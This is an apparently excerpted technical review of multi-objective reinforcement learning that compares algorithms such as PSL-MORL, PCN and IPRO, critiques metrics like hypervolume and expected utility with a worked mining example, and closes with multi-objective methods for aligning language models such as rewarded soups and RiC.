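Liu and colleagues tested PSL-MORL on five simulated robots with two objectives each, and compared eight methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes a method's policies dominate. PSL-MORL had the best average rank, 1.8, against 2.7 for the runner-up, PD-MORL. Most of its advantage came from one robot, an "ant", where its hypervolume was 15 per cent larger than PD-MORL's. On the other four robots it was within 4 per cent of the best competitor, and behind it on two of them. Without the blending, the ant's hypervolume fell by more than 80 per cent.

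Liu and colleagues claim dense coverage of the Pareto front. But PSL-MORL trains its hypernetwork to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\phi(\mathbf{w})}}\right],$$

which is an average of weighted sums. In the mining example it would learn to produce X for weights above 0.5 and Y for weights below, and would produce Z only by mistake. The paper's conclusion does name the restriction to linear utility as a limitation. The claim would be easier to defend if the agent could randomise, since the front then has no dents, but the two learning algorithms in the experiments, DDQN and TD3, both produce deterministic policies. Density isn't guaranteed either. On the hardest version of a task with six objectives, PSL-MORL's result has no value for the spacing between solutions, which according to the paper's definition means that it found only one.

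Other methods also find less than is claimed for them. Liu and colleagues describe PD-MORL as obtaining the entire Pareto front with one network, but the convergence theorem they cite measures errors in weighted sums. Envelope Q-learning and GPI-LS (the LS stands for linear support) also rely on linear weights. Reymond and colleagues point out that most recent work on unknown utility functions assumes linear utility, and that such methods can't find solutions where the front is concave. All these methods are well suited to finding a convex coverage set, but if someone presents that set as the Pareto front, a user who would have chosen Z won't be offered it.

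### Asking for an outcome instead

An algorithm meant to find the whole front needs some other way to tell policies apart. In 2014, Van Moffaert and Nowé proposed Pareto Q-learning in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*. For each action, it learns a set of value vectors instead of a single number. To their knowledge, it was the first method to learn several policies by updating value estimates step by step without using weighted sums. Keeping such sets in a table is practical only when there are few states.

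Reymond and colleagues' Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN) takes a desired return as input instead of weights. The agent first acts at random. Each step of a finished run becomes a training example that records the state, the number of steps left, the action taken and the return that followed. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. If the mining agent has been to Z once, it has an example in which going to Z led to (4, 4), so a user who asks for (4, 4) gets Z. To find better policies, the agent gives the network higher desired returns than it has achieved so far, adds the new runs to its data, and discards examples that no longer help cover the range of trade-offs.

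This works when the same actions always have the same result. In a random environment, a good return may be due to luck. In the earlier medical example, treatment A is equally likely to bring (1, 0) or (0, 1). A patient who asks for (1, 0) gets treatment A because it once produced that result, but has only an even chance of getting (1, 0).

### Searching the front with IPRO

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) introduced Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which has a guarantee that also holds in random environments. IPRO repeatedly uses a method called a Pareto oracle to check whether any allowed policy beats a given point, called a referent, on every objective.

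IPRO first maximises each objective separately. In the mining example this gives X and Y, and their best yields define an ideal point of (10, 10). Minimising each objective gives the opposite corner, (0, 0). Every solution on the front lies in the box between the two corners, and IPRO shrinks the unexplored part of this box step by step. If the oracle returns a policy, IPRO can rule out everything the policy dominates. It can also rule out everything that beats the policy on every objective, because the oracle would not have returned the policy if such a solution existed. If the oracle finds nothing, IPRO rules out everything above the referent.

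| Is there a site that yields more than this of both minerals? | Answer | Largest possible distance to a missing solution |
|---|---|---|
| (before the first question) | | 10 |
| (0, 0) | Z | 4 |
| (4, 0) | No | 4 |
| (0, 4) | No | 0 |

X and Y don't qualify as answers to the first question, because each yields none of one mineral. W qualifies, but Z dominates it. Once IPRO has Z, two rectangles remain. One contains outcomes with at most 4 tonnes of the first mineral and between 4 and 10 of the second, and the other is its mirror image. The best conceivable site in the first rectangle yields (4, 10), which is 4 tonnes better than Y on one mineral and equal on the other. The last column comes from comparisons like this one. If $\mathcal{B}$ contains the best corners of the unexplored regions and $\mathcal{F}$ the value vectors found so far, every undiscovered solution on the front is within

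$$\max_{\mathbf{b} \in \mathcal{B}}\ \min_{\mathbf{V} \in \mathcal{F}}\ \max_i\, |b_i - V_i|$$

of a known one on each objective. A researcher can stop as soon as this distance is small enough.

The oracle solves a single-objective problem. Röpke and colleagues use the Tchebycheff function from earlier but replace the ideal point with the referent, so a higher score means a value vector is further above the referent. With weights of 0.1, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the referent at (0, 0), Z scores 0.408, W scores 0.306, and X and Y each score 0.01, so the oracle returns Z.

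With an exact oracle and a positive tolerance, IPRO reaches an approximate front in a finite number of steps. If the tolerance divides each objective into ten parts, it takes at most $10^d - 9^d$ steps for $d$ objectives, which is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. Each step may involve training an agent, so the guarantee has little practical use beyond a few objectives, although the worst case may be rare.

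The larger problem is that exact oracles are hard to obtain. The oracle's question is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so Röpke and colleagues use ordinary deep learning algorithms and accept that these will sometimes be wrong. If a later solution contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO corrects its record. But if the oracle fails to find Z at the first question, IPRO rules out the whole box, reports a distance of 0 and stops, so no later solution can reveal the mistake.

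This could happen in the mining example with two of the paper's three learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. They train policies that may randomise, and choosing between X and Y with equal probability scores 0.51 on the Tchebycheff function, better than Z's 0.408. To get a deterministic policy, the agent then always takes its most probable action. The result is X or Y, neither of which answers the question. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that this step can change the policy, but report that the policies usually become deterministic on their own. Their results on a benchmark with a concave front support this.

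### How do the methods compare?

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO, using three different learning algorithms, with PCN and two methods that use linear weights. The table gives the largest distance from a solution on the front to the nearest one found, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3 objectives) | MO-Reacher (4 objectives) |
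|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Deep Sea Treasure is another version of the submarine task, and its front has concave parts. GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning missed solutions there, as the theory predicts. Minecart's designers gave it a convex front, and the same two methods came closest to it. MO-Reacher's front is mostly convex, yet IPRO with A2C did best, so the shape of the front isn't the only thing that affects which method does best. IPRO needed more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time. Since nobody knew the true fronts for certain, Röpke and colleagues measured distance from the pooled solutions of all methods and runs. A distance of 0 therefore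 means only that no other run found anything more.

IPRO is designed to find the Pareto front, but it is evaluated partly by utility. The evaluation samples increasing utility functions, each representing a user, and reports the most utility any of these users would lose by choosing from the set a method found instead of the pooled front. By this measure, IPRO with A2C or PPO did best on Minecart, although the linear methods came closer to the front. Conversely, PSL-MORL trains on weighted sums, which are utility functions, but Liu and colleagues score it by hypervolume, which doesn't involve one.

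### When the utility function is known but not linear

Each of IPRO's questions requires maximising a known nonlinear function. A user who can state a nonlinear utility function before training presents the same problem, and needs it solved only once. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as the reward it brings plus the value of the best continuation. Q-learning, which Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, calls the best-known method that works without a model of the environment, turns it into an update:

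$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum selects the best continuation without accounting for the rewards the agent has already collected. This is correct with a single reward, because past rewards add the same amount to every option, but not with nonlinear utility, where the best action can depend on past rewards, as with the delivery truck that has to serve two clients.

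The usual fix is to learn a vector $\mathbf{Q}$ for each action, include the rewards collected so far in the state, and choose the action that gives the highest utility for past and future rewards combined. Vamplew and colleagues add that the state must also include the time step when the user discounts future rewards. Two runs can reach the same environment state with the same collected rewards at different times, and the remaining rewards are discounted more in the later run.

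Vamplew and colleagues credit Cai and others with a simpler method for ESR. After each step, the agent's reward is the increase in the utility of everything it has collected so far. In the earlier two-day example of the owner with regular customers, going to X and then Y gives a reward of about 3.2 each day, while two days at Z give 4 and then only 1.7. The daily rewards add up to each plan's utility, so an ordinary algorithm learns the better plan, provided the state includes past earnings. The method works for one utility function at a time, so it can't produce a set of policies for a user whose preferences are still unknown.

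### Averages that hide the best action

Learning vectors creates a problem that Vamplew and colleagues call value function interference. A learned vector is an average over outcomes, and the average can have a lower or higher utility than the outcomes do. In their example, a user's utility is $2v_1 - v_2 v_3$, and the second and third objectives are always negative. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. A second action always yields (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. Under ESR the user should choose the first action, but its average is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so the agent chooses the second. Vamplew and colleagues trained agents on this choice 100 times for each of many settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one of the runs ended with the wrong action. Higher rates sometimes worked, probably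 because the estimate then stays close to the latest outcome instead of the average, but they are unlikely to work in larger problems.

Interference can also occur when nothing is random except the agent's own choices. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. The first offers (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which are equally good, and the second offers (8, −3, −3) and something much worse. The agent should enter the first room and take either option. But if it breaks the tie at random, it learns the average of the two, (7, −3, −3), as the value of the first room, and enters the second instead. With linear utility this can't happen, because an average of equally good outcomes is just as good as each of them.

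Always breaking ties the same way cut the share of runs that failed by almost 30 percentage points. Some runs still failed because changes in the agent's estimates during training affected which option looked better. Lowering one of the tied options by 0.0001 on the first objective let almost every run succeed. So in small problems, the deterministic version of interference may occur only when options are almost exactly tied. It could be more common with neural networks, whose estimates fluctuate by much more than 0.0001.

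Nonlinear utility also makes agents more sensitive to overestimation, a common fault of Q-learning. Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies. But a user of the treasure-hunting submarine might want the most valuable treasure it can reach within 13 time units. A policy that takes 14 is one of the worst for this user. Time counts as a negative reward, so if the agent overestimates every reward total by 2.5, the policy appears to take only 11.5 and becomes the agent's first choice.

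### When the right action depends on other runs

Under SER, a random environment causes a further difficulty, because the best action can depend on what happens in runs that never reach the current state. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, study this with a small task called Space Traders. A ship flies to another planet and back, choosing a route for each leg. The user wants the trip to succeed at least 88 per cent of the time and, given that, to be as fast as possible. Teleporting is fastest but fails too often, which leaves four plans to consider:

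| Outward leg | Return leg | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. But once an agent has reached the other planet, the direct route home succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold, and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent returns directly however it got there. Including past rewards in the state doesn't help, because every ship that arrives has received the same reward on the first objective. To choose correctly, the agent would have to take into account the ships lost on the way out.

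Because the agent will return directly, it can meet the threshold only by flying out indirectly. In 20 training runs, it ended with this slower plan 13 times and with the best plan once. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removes most of the noise from the estimates, all 20 runs ended with the slower plan, so the earlier success was due to chance.

They then tried to repair the method by adding a penalty for losing the ship, from which the agent can tell on arrival how risky its outward leg was. The repaired method found the best plan in 10 of 20 runs, and in all 20 when the learning rate decreased. But when they added one more state between the choice of the direct route and the possible loss of the ship, it found the best plan in none of the 20 runs. Another algorithm keeps track of how often the agent reaches each state and what happens in the runs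 that don't reach it. It found the best plan in 15 of 20 runs on the original task, but in the other five it settled on plans that miss the threshold.

Ding's thesis, which the paper builds on, reports that an agent can reliably reach the right policy by committing to a complete plan at the start, but that this doesn't scale. Space Traders has two states with three actions each, so it has only nine complete plans, but 20 such states would give about 3.5 billion.

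Policy-gradient methods avoid part of the problem because they adjust the whole policy at once. As Röpke and colleagues explain, if the utility function $u$ is differentiable, the direction of improvement under SER is

$$\nabla u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \cdot \nabla_{\theta} \mathbf{V}^{\pi},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. In other words, the agent estimates its average return over all runs, uses the slope of the utility function there as temporary weights, takes an ordinary learning step, and repeats. Lost ships are part of the average. The user's threshold would still have to be smoothed, since a function that jumps has no useful slope at the jump. IPRO's results are consistent with an advantage for such methods: the version with DQN, which learns values, did much worse than the versions with A2C and PPO on Minecart and MO-Reacher. Chance can't be the whole explanation,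 though, because MO-Reacher is deterministic.

### Training for more than one environment

All these algorithms train and test an agent in the same environment. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines a learning goal under each approach for an agent that will face many environments. The axiomatic goal is the set of all policies that are undominated in at least one environment. The utility-based goal is a set that contains, for every weight vector, a policy with the highest average utility across environments.

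These goals can conflict when the agent can't tell which environment it is in. Suppose one site yields (10, 10) in the north and nothing in the south, another does the reverse, and a third yields (8, 8) in both. If north and south are equally likely, the third site is best on average for every choice of weights. But in each region one of the other sites dominates it, so it isn't in the axiomatic set. If the agent can see which region it is in, it can go to the site that yields (10, 10) there, and the goals no longer conflict.

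Current algorithms are far from either goal. The paper tested eight of them on six groups of environments and measured the hypervolume of the solutions they found relative to that of the best known front, so a perfect agent would score 1. The best scores ranged from 0.66 for landing a spacecraft to 0.07 for the video game Super Mario Bros. The top scorer was always GPI-LS or a version of MORL/D, both of which train on linear weights. The best current results therefore come from methods that would miss Z, though this doesn't show that linear weights generalise better, since only a few of the algorithms tested did without them.

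The paper also reports that learning a set of policies can help even when the user has a single, fixed reward. On a hopping robot, several of the multi-objective methods outperformed a single-objective agent on that agent's own reward. On slippery ground, for example, the best policy put more weight on keeping the torso upright. The single-objective agent had as many attempts as there were policies in the other agents' sets, but the comparison still favours the sets, because their best policy was chosen after all of them had been tested in each environment. A user would have to find the right weights again whenever the ground changed.

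## How should a set of policies be scored?

Algorithms rarely find a complete Pareto front or coverage set, so researchers need a way to compare imperfect sets. *MOMAland* points out that the fronts from two algorithms can be intertwined, with each better in a different region. Suppose the mining agent must commit to one site, and one algorithm returns {X, Y} while another returns {Z}. X yields 10 tonnes of one mineral only, Y yields 10 tonnes of the other only, and Z yields 4 tonnes of each, so no policy in either set dominates one in the other. A metric reduces each set to a number so that the sets can be ranked, but the ranking depends on the metric.

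### Five metrics

Let $S$ be the set of value vectors an algorithm found and $F$ the Pareto front. Hypervolume is the volume of the outcomes that $S$ dominates, measured from a reference point $\mathbf{r}$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\text{HV}(S; \mathbf{r}) = \text{volume}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{V} \in S} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{V}]\right)$$

With two objectives, each value vector spans a rectangle from the reference point, and hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover.

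Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, so lower is better. If $\tilde{S}_j(i)$ is the $i$-th highest value in $S$ on objective $j$, then

$$\text{Sp}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|-1} \sum_{j} \sum_{i=1}^{|S|-1} \left(\tilde{S}_j(i) - \tilde{S}_j(i+1)\right)^2.$$

The additive epsilon indicator is the smallest amount that, added to every objective of every solution in $S$, would let $S$ match or beat the whole front:

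$$I_{\epsilon}(S) = \max_{\mathbf{V} \in F}\ \min_{\mathbf{V}' \in S}\ \max_i\ (V_i - V'_i)$$

These three metrics compare value vectors without asking who will use the policies, so Hayes and colleagues call them axiomatic. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued for comparing algorithms by what users gain, and proposed two metrics. The expected utility metric (EUM) is the average utility of users who each pick their favourite policy from $S$. Maximal utility loss (MUL) is the most that any user loses by choosing from $S$ instead of the full optimal set $S^*$:

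$$\text{EUM}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\left[\max_{\mathbf{V} \in S} u(\mathbf{V})\right] \qquad \text{MUL}(S) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \left(\max_{\mathbf{V} \in S^*} u(\mathbf{V}) - \max_{\mathbf{V} \in S} u(\mathbf{V})\right)$$

The first requires a prior $P$, which is a probability distribution over utility functions, while the second requires only a class $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions. Both formulas use SER. In the table, the users have linear utility with uniformly distributed weights.

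| Metric | {X, Y} | {Z} | {X, Y, Z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 21 | 25 | 37 |
| Hypervolume from (−2, −2) | 44 | 36 | 60 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 200 | undefined | 52 |
| Epsilon indicator (lower is better) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 7.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Maximal utility loss (lower is better) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Measured from (−1, −1), for example, X and Y each cover an 11 by 1 rectangle. The rectangles overlap in a 1 by 1 square, so together they cover an area of 21. Z covers a 5 by 5 square, an area of 25. The better of X and Y is worth between 5 and 10 to a user, depending on the user's weights, and 7.5 on average. Someone who wants only the first mineral gets 10 from X and 4 from Z, so having Z instead of X loses them 6.

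### What hypervolume assumes

{Z} has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0) or (−1, −1), but {X, Y} has the larger one when it is (−2, −2). The order changes when both coordinates of the reference point fall below −4/3. Nothing about the mine or its owner determines where the reference point should be.

According to *MOMAland*, researchers usually estimate the worst possible value of each objective. Röpke and colleagues use the worst values that occur on the front itself, and warn that the choice can distort the results. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* avoids choosing by rescaling each objective so that the front runs from 0 to 1, and measuring from the origin. It then divides the result by the hypervolume of the best known front. But in the mining example, this method gives {Z} a perfect 1 and {X, Y} a 0. The end points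 of any front with two objectives also score 0, because the best policy for one objective has the lowest value on the other, so its rectangle has no area.

According to the paper, hypervolume also favours objectives with large values. This is a problem when averaging over several environments, as the paper does, but not when comparing two sets in the same environment. For example, measuring the first mineral in kilos instead of tonnes multiplies every area by 1,000, which leaves the order unchanged as long as the reference point is converted too.

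Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to any real-world notion of value. A new solution at the far end of the front can add a lot of volume even if it interests nobody, while a valuable one close to existing solutions adds little. They also consider the metric inapplicable when utility is known to be linear. In the table, adding Z to {X, Y} raises the hypervolume by 16 for every reference point, although no owner who sells at market prices would choose Z.

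Hypervolume does correspond to the utility of one kind of user. Suppose every user demands a minimum amount of each mineral, and has a utility of 1 if the site meets both demands and 0 otherwise. If the demands are spread evenly over the square from (0, 0) to (10, 10), {Z} satisfies 16 per cent of users and {X, Y} practically none. These shares equal each set's hypervolume divided by the area of the square. Moving the reference point to (−2, −2) extends the range of demands below zero, and a user with a negative demand doesn't need that mineral at all. One user in six then doesn't need the first mineral, and one in six doesn't need the second, so {X, Y} now satisfies 31 per cent of users and {Z} 25 per cent. Choosing a reference point therefore in effect sets the share of users who don't need a given mineral.

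Sparsity is even less informative alone. Removing X from the full front leaves sparsity at 52 but lowers expected utility from 7.5 to 5.8. Two nearly identical policies would have a sparsity close to 0. Researchers therefore report sparsity alongside hypervolume, but the combination can be confusing too. On the easiest version of the six-objective task on which Liu and colleagues tested PSL-MORL, all three methods have a hypervolume of 6,920.58. Only PSL-MORL has a sparsity value, and the paper says the other two have none because they found a single policy. But any additional undominated policy increases hypervolume unless it is no better than the reference point on some objective, so either PSL-MORL's extra policies earned nothing on some objective or the missing values have another cause.

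### The reservoir experiment

Hayes and colleagues compare hypervolume and expected utility on a simulated dam. The state is the amount of water in the reservoir, which changes with the rain. At each step, the agent decides how much water to release, aiming to avoid flooding upstream and meet demand downstream. On average, too little water flows in to meet the demand, so the agent has to store some, which makes a flood more likely.

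They used multi-objective natural evolution strategies (MONES), which learns a probability distribution over policies. Each policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 units. MONES draws each weight from its own normal distribution, whose mean and standard deviation it learns. In each of 30 iterations, it draws 50 policies, runs each one ten times, and shifts the distributions towards policies that are undominated and differ from their neighbours. In the last iteration, 11 of the 50 policies were undominated, and 48 were reasonably close to the front.

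Hayes and colleagues tracked training by computing hypervolume from the worst return at any point, and expected utility for uniformly distributed linear weights. Both metrics levelled off after about 15 iterations. At iteration 7, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent. They conclude that hypervolume is correlated with the quality of a solution set but doesn't reflect the user's utility.

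The mining example shows that the conclusion is right, but these percentages are weak evidence for it. The returns in this problem are negative (for example, −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for unmet demand), so any weighted sum of them is too. Expected utility can therefore double only when measured from some lower baseline, and a different baseline would give a different percentage. The 30 per cent also depends on the reference point. The choice of users is odd as well, because the example assumes only that utility is increasing, while the metric includes only users with linear utility.

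Hayes and colleagues also ran a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times, with weights drawn uniformly. Most runs ended close to the same outcome, (−1.0, −10.7), while the policies from MONES were spread out. They count this spread as an advantage of MONES, which also needed only one training run. But one policy can be best for many weights, so a cluster of policies may serve users with linear utility well. Computing expected utility for both methods would have settled this, but they computed it only for MONES.

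### Which users should count?

The main objection to utility metrics is that the evaluator has to specify users' utility functions. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that expected utility means little without a good prior over these functions. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses hypervolume as its main metric because it is often infeasible to specify a meaningful utility function for a simulated robot or a video game. The objection is weaker when a real user exists. For example, if utility is the revenue a policy brings in, one can measure it.

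Without such knowledge, most researchers use linear utility with uniform weights, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey of methods. MORL-Baselines, a widely used library, also computes expected utility with a weighted sum by default, according to the *Performance indicators* page of its documentation.

Under this prior, an algorithm gains nothing by finding Z, because {X, Y} and {X, Y, Z} have the same expected utility and the same maximal loss in the table. Yet the owner with regular customers prefers Z to both X and Y, because that owner's utility is the sum of the square roots of the yields. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the GPI-LS algorithm, reports a maximal loss close to zero on a submarine task for users with linear utility. An algorithm can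 achieve this result and still miss every policy in a dent of the front. GPI-LS missed all such policies on the concave version of that task in IPRO's experiments.

A defender of utility metrics can reply that the fault lies in the prior, which one can change. Suppose some of the owners are alloy makers like the one in the earlier example, with the smaller of the two yields as their utility. The others have linear utility as before. If a share $p$ of the owners are alloy makers, the expected utilities are

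$$\{X, Y\}:\ 7.5\,(1-p) \qquad \{Z\}:\ 4 \qquad \{X, Y, Z\}:\ 7.5\,(1-p) + 4p.$$

Finding Z now raises the score whenever there are any alloy makers, and {Z} scores higher than {X, Y} once alloy makers exceed about 47 per cent of owners. This is more useful than the answer hypervolume gives, because a mining company can find out how many of its customers make alloys but couldn't use a survey to choose a reference point.

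Röpke and colleagues show how to do this without knowing the users. To sample increasing utility functions for IPRO's evaluation, they divide the range of each objective into six parts, draw a random slope between 0 and 5 for every cell of the resulting grid, add up the slopes, and rescale each function to run from 0 to 1. The sampling method is still a choice, and they note that it leans towards risk-averse users. The rescaling is also a choice. It gives every user's best conceivable outcome the same utility, which matters when comparing or averaging utilities across people.

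Maximal loss can be computed without probabilities, but the class of users must be limited. If the class included every increasing utility function with values between 0 and 1, some user would have a utility near 1 for Z and near 0 for X and Y, and another would have the reverse. Both {X, Y} and {Z} would then have a maximal loss of nearly 1, as would any set that misses even one value vector on the front.

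### How the epsilon indicator limits the loss

A limit on how steep utility can be prevents this. Hayes and colleagues credit Zintgraf and colleagues with the result that maximal loss is bounded if utility has such a limit and the set is known to be within some $\epsilon$ of the optimal one. To see why, suppose that utility never falls when an objective improves, and that raising every objective by $\epsilon$ raises it by at most $L\epsilon$. Let $\mathbf{V}^*$ be the user's favourite value vector on the front. If the epsilon indicator of $S$ is $\epsilon$, some $\mathbf{V}'$ in $S$ falls short of $\mathbf{V}^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ on every objective. Therefore,

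$$u(\mathbf{V}^*) \le u(\mathbf{V}' + \epsilon \mathbf{1}) \le u(\mathbf{V}') + L\epsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The user loses at most $L\epsilon$ by choosing from $S$.

Weighted sums whose weights add up to 1 have $L = 1$, and so does the alloy makers' utility. No such user loses more than 4 with {X, Y} or more than 6 with {Z}. Alloy makers lose exactly 4 with {X, Y}, and owners who want only one mineral lose exactly 6 with {Z}. In general, the epsilon indicator equals the maximal loss over all utility functions with $L = 1$. For any $\mathbf{V}^*$ on the front, $\min_i (V_i - V^*_i)$ is such a function, and a user with this utility loses exactly the amount by which the set falls short of $\mathbf{V}^*$. Hayes and colleagues classify the indicator as axiomatic, but it also measures utility loss, for a much wider class of users than the linear ones. It is probably the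 best default when one knows little about the users.

The guarantee doesn't cover the owner with regular customers, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero. It also doesn't cover a user whose utility jumps at a threshold. Objectives in different units need a common scale before a single $\epsilon$ can apply meaningfully to all of them.

Both the epsilon indicator and maximal loss also require the true front or optimal set. Researchers can instead use the pooled solutions of the methods they compare, as in IPRO's evaluation. But if all of these methods rely on linear weights, the pool for the mining problem is {X, Y}, and missing Z does not worsen a method's score on either metric.

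### What recent papers report

Hypervolume is still the one metric that all four papers here report. Liu and colleagues report only hypervolume and sparsity, which they call the most frequently used metrics in the field. *BEAVER* (2025), a set of test environments, adds expected utility to those two. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hypervolume and expected utility, and mentions that expected utility has the advantage of needing no reference point. Röpke and colleagues report hypervolume, maximal loss and the distance to the pooled front. Four papers are too few to show how common each metric is. But of those that measure utility, only Röpke and colleagues consider more than weighted sums.

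Papers also use "expected utility" for two different quantities. In the formula above, users pick the best policy in the set. In *BEAVER* and the 2026 paper, each user gets whatever policy the agent produces for their weights. Suppose an agent goes to X or Y correctly for all other weights, but when the weight on the first mineral is between 0.5 and 0.75, it digs at X for only half the day and returns with (5, 0). This policy doesn't affect hypervolume, because X dominates it. The first version of expected utility stays at 7.5, since the users would pick X, but the second drops to about 6.7. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which averages over 101 evenly spaced weight vectors, similarly notes that expected utility in its own results reveals poor policies that hypervolume and sparsity exclude as dominated. The second version is the better test of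 an agent that takes weights as input, because the agent's users may never see the alternatives.

Either version can mislead if researchers compute it from the value vectors the agent learned, since these may be overestimates. Hayes and colleagues recommend running every policy again in a separate, thorough evaluation before anyone chooses from the set.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports four metrics side by side, and the same algorithm usually ranks first on all of them. On a simulated humanoid, though, an algorithm called CAPQL scores highest on plain hypervolume, while MORL/D scores highest on the other three metrics. The differences in hypervolume and expected utility are well within the variation between runs.

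The metrics differ much more on which tasks are hard. The table gives the best algorithm's average score as a share of the best known front's score. Expected utility is based on 100 weight vectors drawn uniformly.

| Task | Normalised hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 12% | 47% |
| Maze with lava | 37% | 6% |

(The score of 0.07 for Super Mario Bros. given earlier is lower because it leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.) Of the paper's six tasks, Super Mario Bros. is the hardest by hypervolume and the maze is the hardest by expected utility. The shares of expected utility also depend on where one sets zero. {Z} achieves 53 per cent of the mining front's expected utility. If every site yielded 10 tonnes more of each mineral, it would achieve 80 per cent, but its users would lose as much as before. Reporting the loss in tonnes avoids this problem.

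## Which approach do methods for aligning language models take?

Many proposed methods let users choose how a language model trades off objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the papers describe the result as a Pareto front, but the training nearly always maximises weighted sums of the objectives, so it is designed for users with linear utility.

### Several reward models for one language model

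A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a run ends when the response is complete. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. It predicts that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

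$$\sigma\left(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, and penalise it for moving too far from the original model. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that this commits every user to a single average preference that the developer chose.

Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness give each response a vector of scores $\mathbf{r}(x, y)$. Some developers still combine the scores before training, which produces one policy with one trade-off between the two goals. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) takes this approach, and reports that Llama 2-Chat balances two reward models during training.

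Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) instead trains a separate model for each preference vector $\mathbf{w}$, whose weights add up to 1. Each model maximises

$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x, y)\right],$$

where the average is over prompts and responses. This is expensive. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, needed eleven training runs and 102 hours on a graphics processor to cover eleven preference vectors.

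### From rewarded soups to conditioned models

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and others proposed in 2023, need only one training run per objective. Each run starts from the same model and produces an expert with parameters $\theta^{(m)}$. To serve a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$, one averages the experts' parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)}$$

A user who wants 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness gets a model whose parameters are 0.8 times those of the harmless expert plus 0.2 times those of the helpful one. Nobody trains this model, so it is not guaranteed to maximise the user's weighted sum or any other utility function. Lee and colleagues point out that the method assumes behaviour changes smoothly with the parameters.

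Multi-objective decoding combines the experts' predictions of the next token instead. There is a mathematical reason to expect this to work. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy for weights $\mathbf{w}$ is

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

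Putting all the weight on one objective in the same formula gives the expert for that objective. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for a whole response, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescaling gives $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$, so the target is still a weighted sum of the objectives. Doing this token by token is only an approximation, and it requires running every expert for every token.

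Two methods from 2024 need only one model. Panacea adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers and inserts the preference vector into them. It trains on weighted sums with randomly drawn weights, much like the weight-conditioned networks in control tasks. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) resembles the Pareto Conditioned Network. It labels responses with the scores they achieved and trains the model by supervised learning to produce a response that matches the scores in the prompt. This avoids weighted sums in training, but a user with weights needs a rule for converting them into target scores. RiC seems to depend heavily on its reward models. When Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, RiC's front fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods.

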